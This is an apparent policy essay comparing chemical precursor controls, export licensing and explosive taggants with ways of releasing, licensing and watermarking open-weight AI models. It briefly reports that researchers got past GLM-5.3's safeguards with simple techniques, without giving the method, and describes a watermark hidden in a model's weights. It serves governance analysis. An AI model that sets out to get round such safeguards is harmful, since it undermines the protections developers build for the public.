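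Cunningham and Liu studied the rules over a longer period. They predicted each month's figure from earlier months, then tested whether the series shifted when a rule took effect. Their 2003 study found that hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada fell by a third or more after the rules that took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997, which covered the forms of the chemicals that large producers used. An October 1996 rule on ephedrine mixed with other drugs, which small producers favoured, had little or no effect. Their 2005 study found a similar pattern in Californian arrests, which fell by roughly a third or more after the rules aimed at large producers and later rose again.

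These studies are not fully independent of Dobkin and Nicosia's. The 1995 rule took effect in August, three months after the DEA closed the two suppliers, so the closures probably caused some of the fall that Cunningham and Liu attribute to the rule. The studies do agree that large producers were vulnerable. These producers needed a great deal of material every month from a small number of sellers.

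### Many small purchases

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect during 2006, required shops to screen customers buying medicines that contained pseudoephedrine. Shops had to keep these medicines out of customers' reach, check photo identification and record each sale in a log. A customer could buy at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in thirty days.

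Producers responded by recruiting more buyers, a practice American police call smurfing. At 9 grams each, 112 people can buy a kilogram a month without any of them exceeding the limit. At first, one person could also exceed the limit by visiting several shops, because each shop's log, often on paper, covered only its own sales. Many states later linked the logs electronically to block sales over the limit, but linked logs don't detect buyers who use false names or recruits who stay within their allowance.

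The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that police discoveries of methamphetamine laboratories fell steeply after 2004. They rose again after 2007, partly because of smurfing, in which groups of people each buy the legal limit of pseudoephedrine and pool it. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription for the drug. Laboratory discoveries fell sharply in both states, but also in Oregon's neighbours, which had no such rule.

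Production also moved abroad. Large laboratories in Mexico already supplied much of the American market, and when Mexico banned most uses of pseudoephedrine in 2008, they turned to other precursors. According to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, American methamphetamine use declined for a few years after the restrictions, but the share of people who had used it in the past year then rose by 195% from 2010 to 2018. In *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs*, Winkelman, Admon and colleagues (2018) examined about 1.3 million hospital stays between 2003 and 2015 and found that such stays had increased substantially by the end of the period. Use might have risen further without the rules. Fewer home laboratories also mean fewer fires and fewer children exposed to the fumes, which is a gain even if the drug supply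 stays the same.

The Czech methamphetamine market consisted of small producers, and precursor controls seem to have changed who ran it. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* looked for breaks in Czech time series around the time controls were introduced. Arrests and non-fatal poisonings showed no clear improvement, while organised and foreign groups became more involved. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*, a review of British drug policy, notes that American precursor controls in 1989 and 2006 also reduced cocaine availability, but only temporarily.

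### What each way of releasing a model leaves the developer

An AI developer can choose among five broad options. The later ones in this table generally leave it with less knowledge and control.

| Release | What the developer learns | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Accounts, requests and answers | The model, its safeguards and who may use it |
| Vetted testers on the developer's servers | What selected experts find | All of the above, and whether to release the model more widely |
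| Gated download | Who asked for a copy and why | Who gets the next copy |
| Split or hardware-locked copies | When and how much people use the model | Permission for further use, if the lock holds |
| Full publication | Download counts and public derivatives | The next version |

A developer may take several of these steps in turn through staged release, opening access gradually, from vetted testers to the public, and using what happens at each stage to decide on the next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes such a tiered approach and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established the conditions for doing it safely.

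The most detailed account by a company that publishes weights is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026. It describes a release that starts with hosted access for a limited group, widens to monitored access for the public, and may end with publication. In between, the company adds a stage in which customers train the model further with their own data and methods, while the weights stay on its servers. This increases the maximum harm a customer could do, because further training can bring out abilities that prompting can't, but the company can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage.

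Thinking Machines applied part of this approach to two of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested both, and four outside organisations attacked or probed Inkling before release. The company then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than existing open models did, and the company published the weights. The decision was fairly easy because neither model was among the most capable. For stronger models, the company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would stop a release. Without such rules, a developer could call a release "staged" even if it had already fixed the date instead of waiting for evidence.

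### Hosted models and the directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had considered models of this class too disruptive for anyone but a handful of organisations. The public version had safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against questions about sensitive biology.

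Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The directive took effect immediately. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could see its customers' accounts and requests, but it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for everyone.

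The government first let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic could obey an order that a publisher of weights could not have carried out, but it could not apply the order selectively because it had never collected users' nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order less disruptive, but they would also mean asking millions of people for identity documents to use an ordinary product, and storing that information.

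A developer that hosts its model can cap how much each account uses, much like the 9-gram limit, but a misuser can open many accounts, just as producers recruited many buyers. The developer is better placed to detect this than an early pharmacy was, because all the accounts are in one database and it can compare their requests. By September, Anthropic was also sorting customers by purpose. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

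### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company warned that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed two more weeks of testing and hardening, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that a trusted-access programme reserved the most sensitive exploit features for such partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

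On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and its predecessor 24.4%. GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3, the leading open model of the time, but behind the best closed models. The two-week delay therefore held back a level of this skill that people could not yet download elsewhere. But according to Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training. The delay mainly withheld the results of that training, and because the base had been public since June, another well-equipped team could have tried to make similar gains with its own.

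Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu open-sources GLM-5.3 model weights, focusing on agentic coding and cyber defence") reported that Z.ai had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment before publication. Under the licence, only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model need a further security review. By 6 September, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, 37 compressed versions and three versions with further training. Download counts include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of people with a copy may be much lower. Even so, within nine days the model had spread from a list of selected partners to more people than anyone could screen.

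*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai admitted in its announcement that it would have no control over how people modified or used the published model. It therefore had to get anything it wanted from its partners before 28 August.

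Z.ai also offered anonymous early access to a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The model appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, under the name Ox Alpha, and became popular there before Z.ai acknowledged it and published the weights. An anonymous trial can show a developer how ordinary people use a model, since users who don't know who made it have no reason to change their behavior for that developer. But the public can't prepare for the release, because they don't know it is coming.

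Cost restricts the use of published weights to some extent. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible, meaning that people have the equipment and skill to use it. They estimated that Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. GLM-5.3 is nearly twice as large, with 753 billion parameters. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, which implies heavy compression. This keeps the model off most home computers, but cost does not screen users by intention, since a criminal group can rent the processors for a few hours while a university department may be unable to afford them for a year.

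### Gated downloads and the leak of LLaMA

A gated download requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they receive the file. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users for approved uses. Meta had tried something similar in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers applied for access, and Meta considered each case and allowed only non-commercial research.

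Within about a week, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there was no single server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies and kept approving researchers, but people could now get the model without applying. By mid-March, hobbyists were running small versions on laptops. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

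LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026, and the leak did no obvious large-scale harm. But one leak was enough to defeat the screening, and the chance of one grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each approved recipient has a small chance p of leaking the weights, through carelessness, theft or a dishonest employee. If the n recipients act independently, the chance that at least one leaks is

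1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, which would be a good record for any screener, the chance of a public copy is about 2% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. A chemical supplier with the same record would lose only 0.1% of its stock on average, whether it had 20 customers or 1,000.

The risk that a recipient loses the file also grows the longer they hold it. The last column below treats the 0.1% as a monthly risk and applies it over six months, which is about how long open models have lagged behind closed ones in hacking skill.

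| Approved recipients | Chance of a leak if each has a single 0.1% risk | Chance within six months if the risk recurs monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.8% |

Real leak rates are unknown, and the risks of leaks from different recipients are not independent, since many recipients may use the same insecure software or hire from the same pool of people. The figures still suggest that a gated download can protect a model for some months if only a few dozen organisations receive it. If thousands receive it, the developer should plan as though the weights were already public.

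Giving a model to more recipients can cancel the benefit of stricter vetting. If vetting cut each recipient's risk of leaking the model from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of a leak among a thousand recipients would still be about 10%, the same as among a hundred recipients under the looser standard. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a tester can still do harm by misusing a hosted account, but can't pass the model on to others.

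### Copies that need permission to run

A few proposals would let people hold a copy of a model that runs only with the developer's help. One is to split the model, so that the developer keeps, say, the last ten of its 80 layers. The user's machine computes the first 70 and sends the intermediate numbers to the developer, which finishes the calculation and returns the answer. The developer learns how often each customer uses the model and can refuse to finish a request. It does not receive the text itself, although the intermediate numbers may reveal much of it. The user cannot work offline, though that is one of the main reasons for wanting a copy.

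With a hardware lock, the developer encrypts the weights, and a processor decrypts them only when it has an authorised key. Tse and colleagues describe such methods as promising in concept, but nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model. They also mention research on placing selected abilities in separate modules during training, so that a developer could withhold those modules and publish the rest. That has worked only in small models.

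The same calculation applies to locks as to gated downloads, so a lock would have to withstand its most skilled attacker as well as its average one. Someone would also have to issue keys for as long as people use the model. If the developer went bankrupt or left the market, a hospital could lose a system it had paid for, much as Anthropic's customers lost theirs in June.

### What screening costs and what it buys

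Screening takes time and paperwork, which burden small organisations more. A bank has staff who can fill in a security questionnaire, but a two-person company may have to stop work to do it. The questions that independent researchers want to study may also look like misuse. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. Its plan offers vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals before publication, which would preserve some of that work but still miss people the developer has never heard of.

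Screening can affect people it was never meant for, as the medicine trade shows. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026), which also sets the yearly limits on making and importing ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, answers 5,044 comments from patients, doctors, companies and others. Some comments about opioids said that wholesalers flag any increase in a pharmacy's orders of controlled medicines as suspicious. Pharmacies then hesitate to order more, even for hospice patients, because they fear losing their supplier. The agency replied, correctly, that its quotas impose no such limits on pharmacies. But a wholesaler that may be punished for supplying a bad customer, and suffers little for refusing a good one, will refuse too often. An AI company that had to vouch for every recipient would have the same incentive to refuse.

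Screening mostly gives defenders more time. The methamphetamine controls worked best in the first months, while producers looked for other supplies. Delaying a model's release is similar, but the delay ends for everyone at once, when the weights are published or leak. Defenders had about five months with Mythos Preview before similar open models arrived, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks. Z.ai's hardening of the model in that period did not last, since Fasano and colleagues later got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques. Any benefit from the delay must therefore have come mainly from what the partners found and from the warning to everyone else that the model was coming.

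Two weeks is a short warning, because after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and thousands of organisations have to install it. Epoch AI's experiment, in which GLM-5.3 built attacks from published Firefox fixes, suggests that installing fixes is the step that matters most. Thinking Machines compares staged access to the private period that software companies get to repair a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. The comparison fits best when the developer bases the delay on how long repairs take.

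For a model that is clearly ahead of other open models in a dangerous skill, the best-supported course is to give a few dozen defenders access on the developer's servers, announce the planned release, and postpone it if repairs are running late. Once someone else publishes a model with the same abilities, misusers can download that one, and further screening would mostly delay the researchers and small companies willing to apply.

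## Passing conditions of use down the chain

Screening covers only the first recipient. A trader can resell a drum of chemicals, and anyone who downloads a model can upload it again under another name. Suppliers of both try to control later use by attaching conditions. The first recipient promises to use the product only in certain ways, and often to hold the next recipient to the same promise. Governments have relied on such promises in the chemical trade since long before language models were published, and court records show how some of the controls failed.

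### What the buyer of a chemical signs

An end-use statement is a buyer's signed declaration of what a product is for and where it will go. A typical one names the buyer, the final user, the chemical, the quantity and the purpose, and includes a promise not to make weapons with the goods or re-export them without permission. The exporter compares the statement with what it knows about the customer, then sends it to its government with the export licence application. Officials may check it against intelligence or ask an embassy to visit the factory named on the form. Only a small share of buyers receive a visit, so the exporter and the government are usually judging the buyer's own account.

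The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules and adds rules for exports to states that have not joined it.

| Schedule | Typical contents | Exports to states outside the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons and their closest precursors | Banned |
| 2 | Precursors that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol | Banned since 2000 |
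| 3 | Precursors that industry uses in bulk | Allowed with an end-use certificate from the receiving government |

The certificate must state that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. It must also list their types and quantities, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. A government's assurance is more reliable than a trader's, unless the government itself wants the weapons. Only a few states are outside the convention, among them Egypt, Israel and North Korea, so most of the trade depends on national licensing.

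### Thiodiglycol for Iraq

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for textile dyes and inks. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, which Iraq used in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population. In April 1984, after a UN investigation confirmed the attacks, a group of governments began to require licences for exporting such chemicals.

A federal appeal judgment in *Aziz v. Alcolac*, Diaz (2011), describes what the American manufacturer Alcolac did next. Kurdish victims had sued the company, and the court took their account as true to decide whether the case could proceed, so parts of it remain allegations. American officials had specifically warned Alcolac that thiodiglycol was subject to export restrictions, but in late 1987 it filled an order for 120 tons from Colimex, a German company. The order was about ten times larger than any Alcolac had received before, and the chemical went on to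 Iran through Singapore. In late 1987 and early 1988 Alcolac also delivered over a million pounds (more than 450 tonnes) to a new customer in Brooklyn, NuKraft Mercantile Corporation, and those shipments reached Iraq. According to the victims, Alcolac knew that NuKraft was a shell company set up to buy the chemical and send it on through a Swiss firm.

Iraq's supplier was a Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) records that he bought more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and supplied it through companies in several countries. After 1984 Iraq had no other source, which implies that the NuKraft shipments were part of his trade. The Hague District Court (2010) counted 20 deliveries, making up over a third of the thiodiglycol Iraq imported in the 1980s.

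On paper, Alcolac had sold to one firm in Germany and another in Brooklyn. An end-use statement would not have changed much, because a company created to hide a destination will sign whatever the form requires. Alcolac was in the best position to stop the sales. It had received official warnings, an order ten times the usual size, and a stranger's request for a million pounds of dye solvent. It also had a reason not to ask questions, since NuKraft planned to order three to six million pounds a year.

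Alcolac pleaded guilty in 1989 to one export offence over the Colimex order, and prosecutors did not charge it over NuKraft. The victims' lawsuit failed because the court required proof that Alcolac had meant to help the attacks, not just that it knew where the chemical was going. A Dutch appeal court did not sentence van Anraat until 2007, when it gave him 17 years for complicity in war crimes. The Supreme Court later reduced the sentence by six months.

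The prosecutor also asked for about €1.09 million of his profits. Under the law of the time, the court could take only the profit it could connect to nine particular gas attacks, so the judges used witness statements to estimate how many bombs had fallen in each. The court ordered him to pay €3,493, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. If a court has this much difficulty connecting a country's only supplier to particular attacks, it will have more with a model that thousands of people have copied.

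### Solvents for Syria

Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make nerve agents. It is not on the convention's schedules, and Syria joined the convention in 2013 anyway, so the certificate rule did not apply. Instead, EU sanctions on Syria required prior authorisation for exports of high-purity isopropanol. Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian firms (a chemical trader and two companies that handled shipping and customs papers) sent 168 tonnes to Syria and Lebanon without licences. An Antwerp court convicted all three in February 2019, although nobody showed that the chemical had gone into weapons. The court fined the firms and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

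Unlike NuKraft, these firms declared their shipments and did not hide where the goods were going. They said they had not known about the licence requirement and that customs had let the goods through. They had no licence, and for more than two years the officials who should have asked for it did not. This kind of failure is fairly easy to prevent, because a customs computer can check a chemical and a destination against a list without anyone having to work out whether a firm is lying.

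### How a licence is meant to bind strangers

A model licence is the developer's permission to use the weights, subject to any conditions the developer sets. An acceptable use policy lists the uses the developer forbids. The two may not fit together well, or at all.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. They let anyone use, alter and sell the model for any purpose, and require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice in copies. A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, also allows wide use and modification but forbids certain uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must pass on the bans too. Meta's licence for its Llama models is similar. It includes an acceptable use policy and adds some commercial conditions. Other developers publish a stand-alone policy listing forbidden uses, alongside a licence that may not mention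 it.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) makes the legal case for use restrictions. It proposes licenses that let developers share their work widely while forbidding uses such as mass surveillance. These licenses would have more force than ethical guidelines because a developer could sue a violator for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property, usually copyright.

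A contract binds only those who agreed to it, whereas copyright binds everyone, including a person who got the file from a friend and never saw the terms, because copying a protected work requires permission and the permission comes with conditions. Restrictions backed by copyright can therefore still apply however many times a file is passed on. However, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, think that weights probably do not qualify for copyright because it requires a human author, though no court has settled the matter. If they are right, the developer has to rely mainly on contract, and each new holder has to agree to the terms.

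Developers have to enforce even a valid licence. Contractor and colleagues warn them that they must detect violations themselves and be ready to go to court or arbitration. The developer of an open-weight model will usually fail to detect violations.

### What the most popular models ask of their users

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Nearly every model had a model card, the page where its developer describes it.

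| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence of any kind | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety information in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The last figure depends on whether Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is counted. Qwen made up 19.2% of the sample, and including it would nearly double the share to about 40%. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the researchers did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Leaving it out seems right, since people who download a Qwen model cannot learn from its page that the policy exists.

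Chae and colleagues find that stand-alone policies are legally weak on consent as well as notice. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without requiring users to accept them or clearly drawing attention to them. A policy can also contradict the licence it accompanies. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting the purpose, and it sets out in full what people must do when they redistribute the work. If a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and bans military use on a separate page, a user can argue that the licence permits such use. The developer cannot add the ban to the licence and still call it open source, because the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on fields of use.

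Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 adapted for models that makes the acceptable use policy part of the licence. They also want hubs to require people to acknowledge the terms before downloading. This would mostly solve the problem of consent for downloads from the developer's own page. But someone who downloads a derivative from another person's page has not accepted the terms unless that person repeats them there and asks for agreement.

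### How quickly the terms disappear

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people who release derived models repeat the original licence's restrictions on harmful uses. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face and worked out which models derived from which. They took 1,916 original models whose licences had such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations. A program searched each licence for the restrictions, and it agreed with the human-checked answer 95% of the time on a test set of 200 licences.

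The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. As a formula, the share left after h generations is roughly

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

so each generation keeps about 59% of what the previous one had. Suppose a company adapts a restricted model to legal work, a hobbyist merges the result with another model, someone else compresses the merged version, and a fourth person trains that on a new language. The chance that the last model's page still shows the original restriction is about 0.59⁴, or 12%. For even half of such models to keep the terms, 84% of people would have to repeat them at each step.

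A restriction that is missing from a model's page may still apply in law, but the public evidence of it is lost. Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from a model's page and its ancestors' pages which restrictions applied. This was possible for 38% of models one generation down and 9% at seven generations. They call seven generations the "governance horizon" because it is the first generation at which the share falls to 20% or less.

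The first generation probably matters more than the seventh, because most descendants are only a few generations from the original and outsiders cannot determine the terms for 62% of the first generation. The decline is uneven, and the share of models whose terms outsiders can determine rises back above half at some points between the second and fourth generations. Seven generations is therefore a convenient cut-off, and a stricter one would be a single generation.

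Xu and colleagues blame the way people record derivation. A Python package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, so anyone can look up their licences. A derivative model contains an altered version of its parent's weights, but users learn which model the parent was only if the maker mentions it. Among packages downstream of strictly licensed software, licences became much less strict over the first two steps and then levelled off. The comparison is loose, because a package that uses another is not a modified copy of it, but it suggests that machine-readable records help.

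Some uploaders replace the terms with weaker ones. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a missing, risky or conflicting licence on 55% of the models it analysed, and gives the example of a Llama 3 derivative relabelled as Apache 2.0. Relabelling is worse than leaving the licence blank, because a user who checks will conclude that everything is allowed.

The terms are even less likely to reach applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub and found that licences written for AI, such as RAILs and Llama's, survived that step only 4.2% of the time. The licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, restricts how it can be used, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it that had a known licence had dropped StarCoder's. Permissive licences survived the whole path from training data to application 95.1% of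 the time. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that developers who cannot satisfy a licence's terms choose a familiar permissive label instead, or none.

The 4.2% figure probably overstates how often people break the rules. An application that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face when it runs does not contain the model, so its licence may properly cover only its own code. Still, people who use the application are unlikely to see the model's restrictions.

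Hubs could fix some of this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a hub gives an unlabelled derivative the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Applying it to half of all unlabelled models left the horizon at seven generations, because many of these models have no labelled ancestor to inherit from. A second rule required every model to declare a licence and treated models whose licences were still unknown as restricted. This rule moved the horizon to between eight and nine generations when the hub applied it to half of the unlabelled models, and to about twenty when the hub applied it to three-quarters.

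Part of that gain comes from how the rule defines success. Treating an unlabelled model as "restricted" gives it a clear status but does not show what its maker wanted, and lawful users would have to follow terms that no one wrote. Both rules also depend on knowing a model's parent, so an uploader who conceals the parent escapes them unless someone can recognise the model by technical means.

### Llama in a Chinese military laboratory

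In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They had adapted the model to gather and process intelligence and answer questions on military matters. Meta's acceptable use policy forbade military and espionage uses. *Beyond the Binary* cites the episode as evidence that developers have little power to enforce such terms.

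Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI. A few days later it made an exception to the same policy, announcing that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

This violation was easy to find because the researchers had described their work in a published paper and named the model. If they had not published, Meta would probably never have known. Meta could not withdraw their copy and had little hope of winning a lawsuit against a military institute in China. The harm was likely small, since the model was already weak by the standards of 2024 and the army could have used a Chinese one. But Meta's terms had no visible effect on the Chinese army, the user that Meta's critics in Washington worried about most.

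The exception for American defence work points to another limitation of acceptable use policies. The developer decides what its policy forbids and may change it for commercial or political reasons, whereas a chemical stays on the convention's schedules until governments agree to remove it.

### Whom the terms still bind

Licences are still useful, because most companies want to stay within the law and have assets that a court can reach. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns American firms that adopting Chinese open-weight models binds them to the developers' contracts. CEPA's concern is the risk to the firms, but the warning also implies that the terms have some force. A bank's lawyers will read a licence before the bank builds on a model, and a start-up that ignores one may have to explain itself when an investor inspects its books. Z.ai seems to have written its licence for GLM-5.3 with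 such readers in mind, since the security review it requires applies only to very large organisations that want to sell access.

The Dutch appeal court hoped van Anraat's sentence would have a similar effect on the chemical trade, by warning people and companies in international trade that insufficient vigilance could involve them in very serious crimes. An inference host is much more exposed to that kind of pressure than a person running a private copy at home, because it has an address, a bank account and customers who would notice a lawsuit.

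Licences also give hubs a reason to remove derivatives built for a purpose that the parent model's licence forbids. The hub can cite the breach of the licence and avoid an argument about what counts as harmful. If the licence is permissive, the hub would have to rely on its own rules. Chae and colleagues' answers to the objection that nobody can enforce use restrictions include removal, delisting, reports from users and better visibility for well-documented models.

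Strict terms can drive away careful users. A ban on medical decision-making, for example, may or may not cover a tool that sorts a hospital's incoming letters by urgency. A hospital lawyer who can't tell will probably recommend a model under Apache 2.0, which bans no uses. The hospital then avoids paying for legal advice, but the developer that tried to prevent misuse loses a responsible user. Short lists of clearly defined banned uses, worded the same way by many developers, would reduce this problem.

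The easiest improvement would be for a hub's software to hold an upload when the uploader names a restricted parent but gives no licence, or gives one that conflicts with the parent's, until the uploader fixes it. Belgian customs failed to make this kind of check. It would restore terms that uploaders forgot or misunderstood, which is probably why most terms go missing. It would not stop an uploader who lies about the parent, just as a form would not have stopped NuKraft.

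## Marking models and tracing copies

To catch an uploader who lies about a model's parent, someone has to recognise the parent from the model itself. Police have a similar problem when they try to trace bomb debris or seized drugs to their source. Some governments have had manufacturers add a marker for this purpose, and chemists have learned to use the traces that production leaves by accident.

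### Taggants and impurities

An identification taggant is a plastic grain, about the size of a speck of pepper, that a manufacturer mixes into an explosive. The order of its coloured layers identifies the manufacturer and the batch. Some grains survive the blast, and investigators who find them can look up which dealers received that batch.

Several American explosives manufacturers tagged part of their output in a trial in the late 1970s. In May 1979 a truck bomb killed a man in the Baltimore area, and investigators found taggants in the wreckage. The code led them to a dealer in West Virginia, but they needed the dealer's sales records to get the killer's name.

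Switzerland has required taggants in commercial explosives since 1980. According to Swiss police figures for 1984 to 1994, investigators solved about 44% of the cases in which they found taggants and about 16% of the others. Taggants probably explain only part of the gap. A bomber who uses a commercial explosive has to buy or steal it, which gives the police other leads, while a homemade mixture leaves fewer.

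The United States studied a national programme twice and adopted neither version. In *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, expected taggants to help against most bombers. But in tests the taggants seemed to make one gunpowder and one booster explosive less stable, which raised doubts about safety. In 1998 the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* advised against compulsory taggants at the level of threat at the time. Many American bombers used gunpowder or mixed their own explosives. The mines and quarries that use most commercial explosives would have paid much of the cost, and gun owners' groups opposed tagging powder.

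Impurity profiling works without the producer's cooperation. A batch of an illegal drug contains small amounts of by-products and leftover solvent, and chemists compare their proportions across seizures. A close match suggests that two seizures came from the same batch or laboratory. A profile can also show which precursors the producer used. American chemists followed the Mexican laboratories' move away from pseudoephedrine this way. The method requires a large collection of earlier samples, though, and laboratories that work in the same way can produce similar profiles.

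### Three questions about a model

AI developers can add a signal on purpose, as with a taggant, or look for traces that training leaves anyway. People often expect either method to show more than it can because they treat three separate questions as one.

| Question | What can answer it | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which model produced this text? | A watermark | Enough of the text, and the developer's secret key |
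| Which model does this one descend from? | A fingerprint, or a comparison of weights | Both sets of weights, or the chance to put questions to the suspect model |
| Who used it? | Neither | Logs, payments or other records |

If GLM-5.3 had a perfect watermark and the police found it in a batch of fraudulent emails, they would know which model wrote the emails but not which of its many users sent them. They would still need records like those the West Virginia dealer kept of its sales. An inference host might have such records, but a person with a private copy would not hand them over.

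### How a watermark gets into the weights

The best-known kind of text watermark works while the model is writing. Before each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as a "green list", and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice little difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of text without the watermark, about 50 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. A text with 80 green tokens is almost five standard deviations above that, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

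A watermark added as the program picks each token does not work for open-weight models, because people who run the weights themselves also control that step. The signal has to be in the weights. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) proposed a fairly simple way to put it there.

1. The developer draws a long list of small random numbers, ξ, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It adds them to the weights of one layer and keeps ξ as the secret key.
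2. It publishes the altered model, which writes at its normal speed.
3. To test a text, the developer goes back to the unaltered model and computes the gradient g, which is the direction in which it would have to move that layer's weights to make the text more probable.
4. It then computes how closely g lines up with the key:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

The marked model more often produces text that the added numbers made more probable, so its output tends to have a high ψ. Under the null hypothesis that the text and the key are independent, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, and a developer that flags only texts with ψ above 2.33 will wrongly flag 1% of such texts. This rate holds for any text written without the key, by a person or by another model, so a student with an unusual style is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than anyone else.

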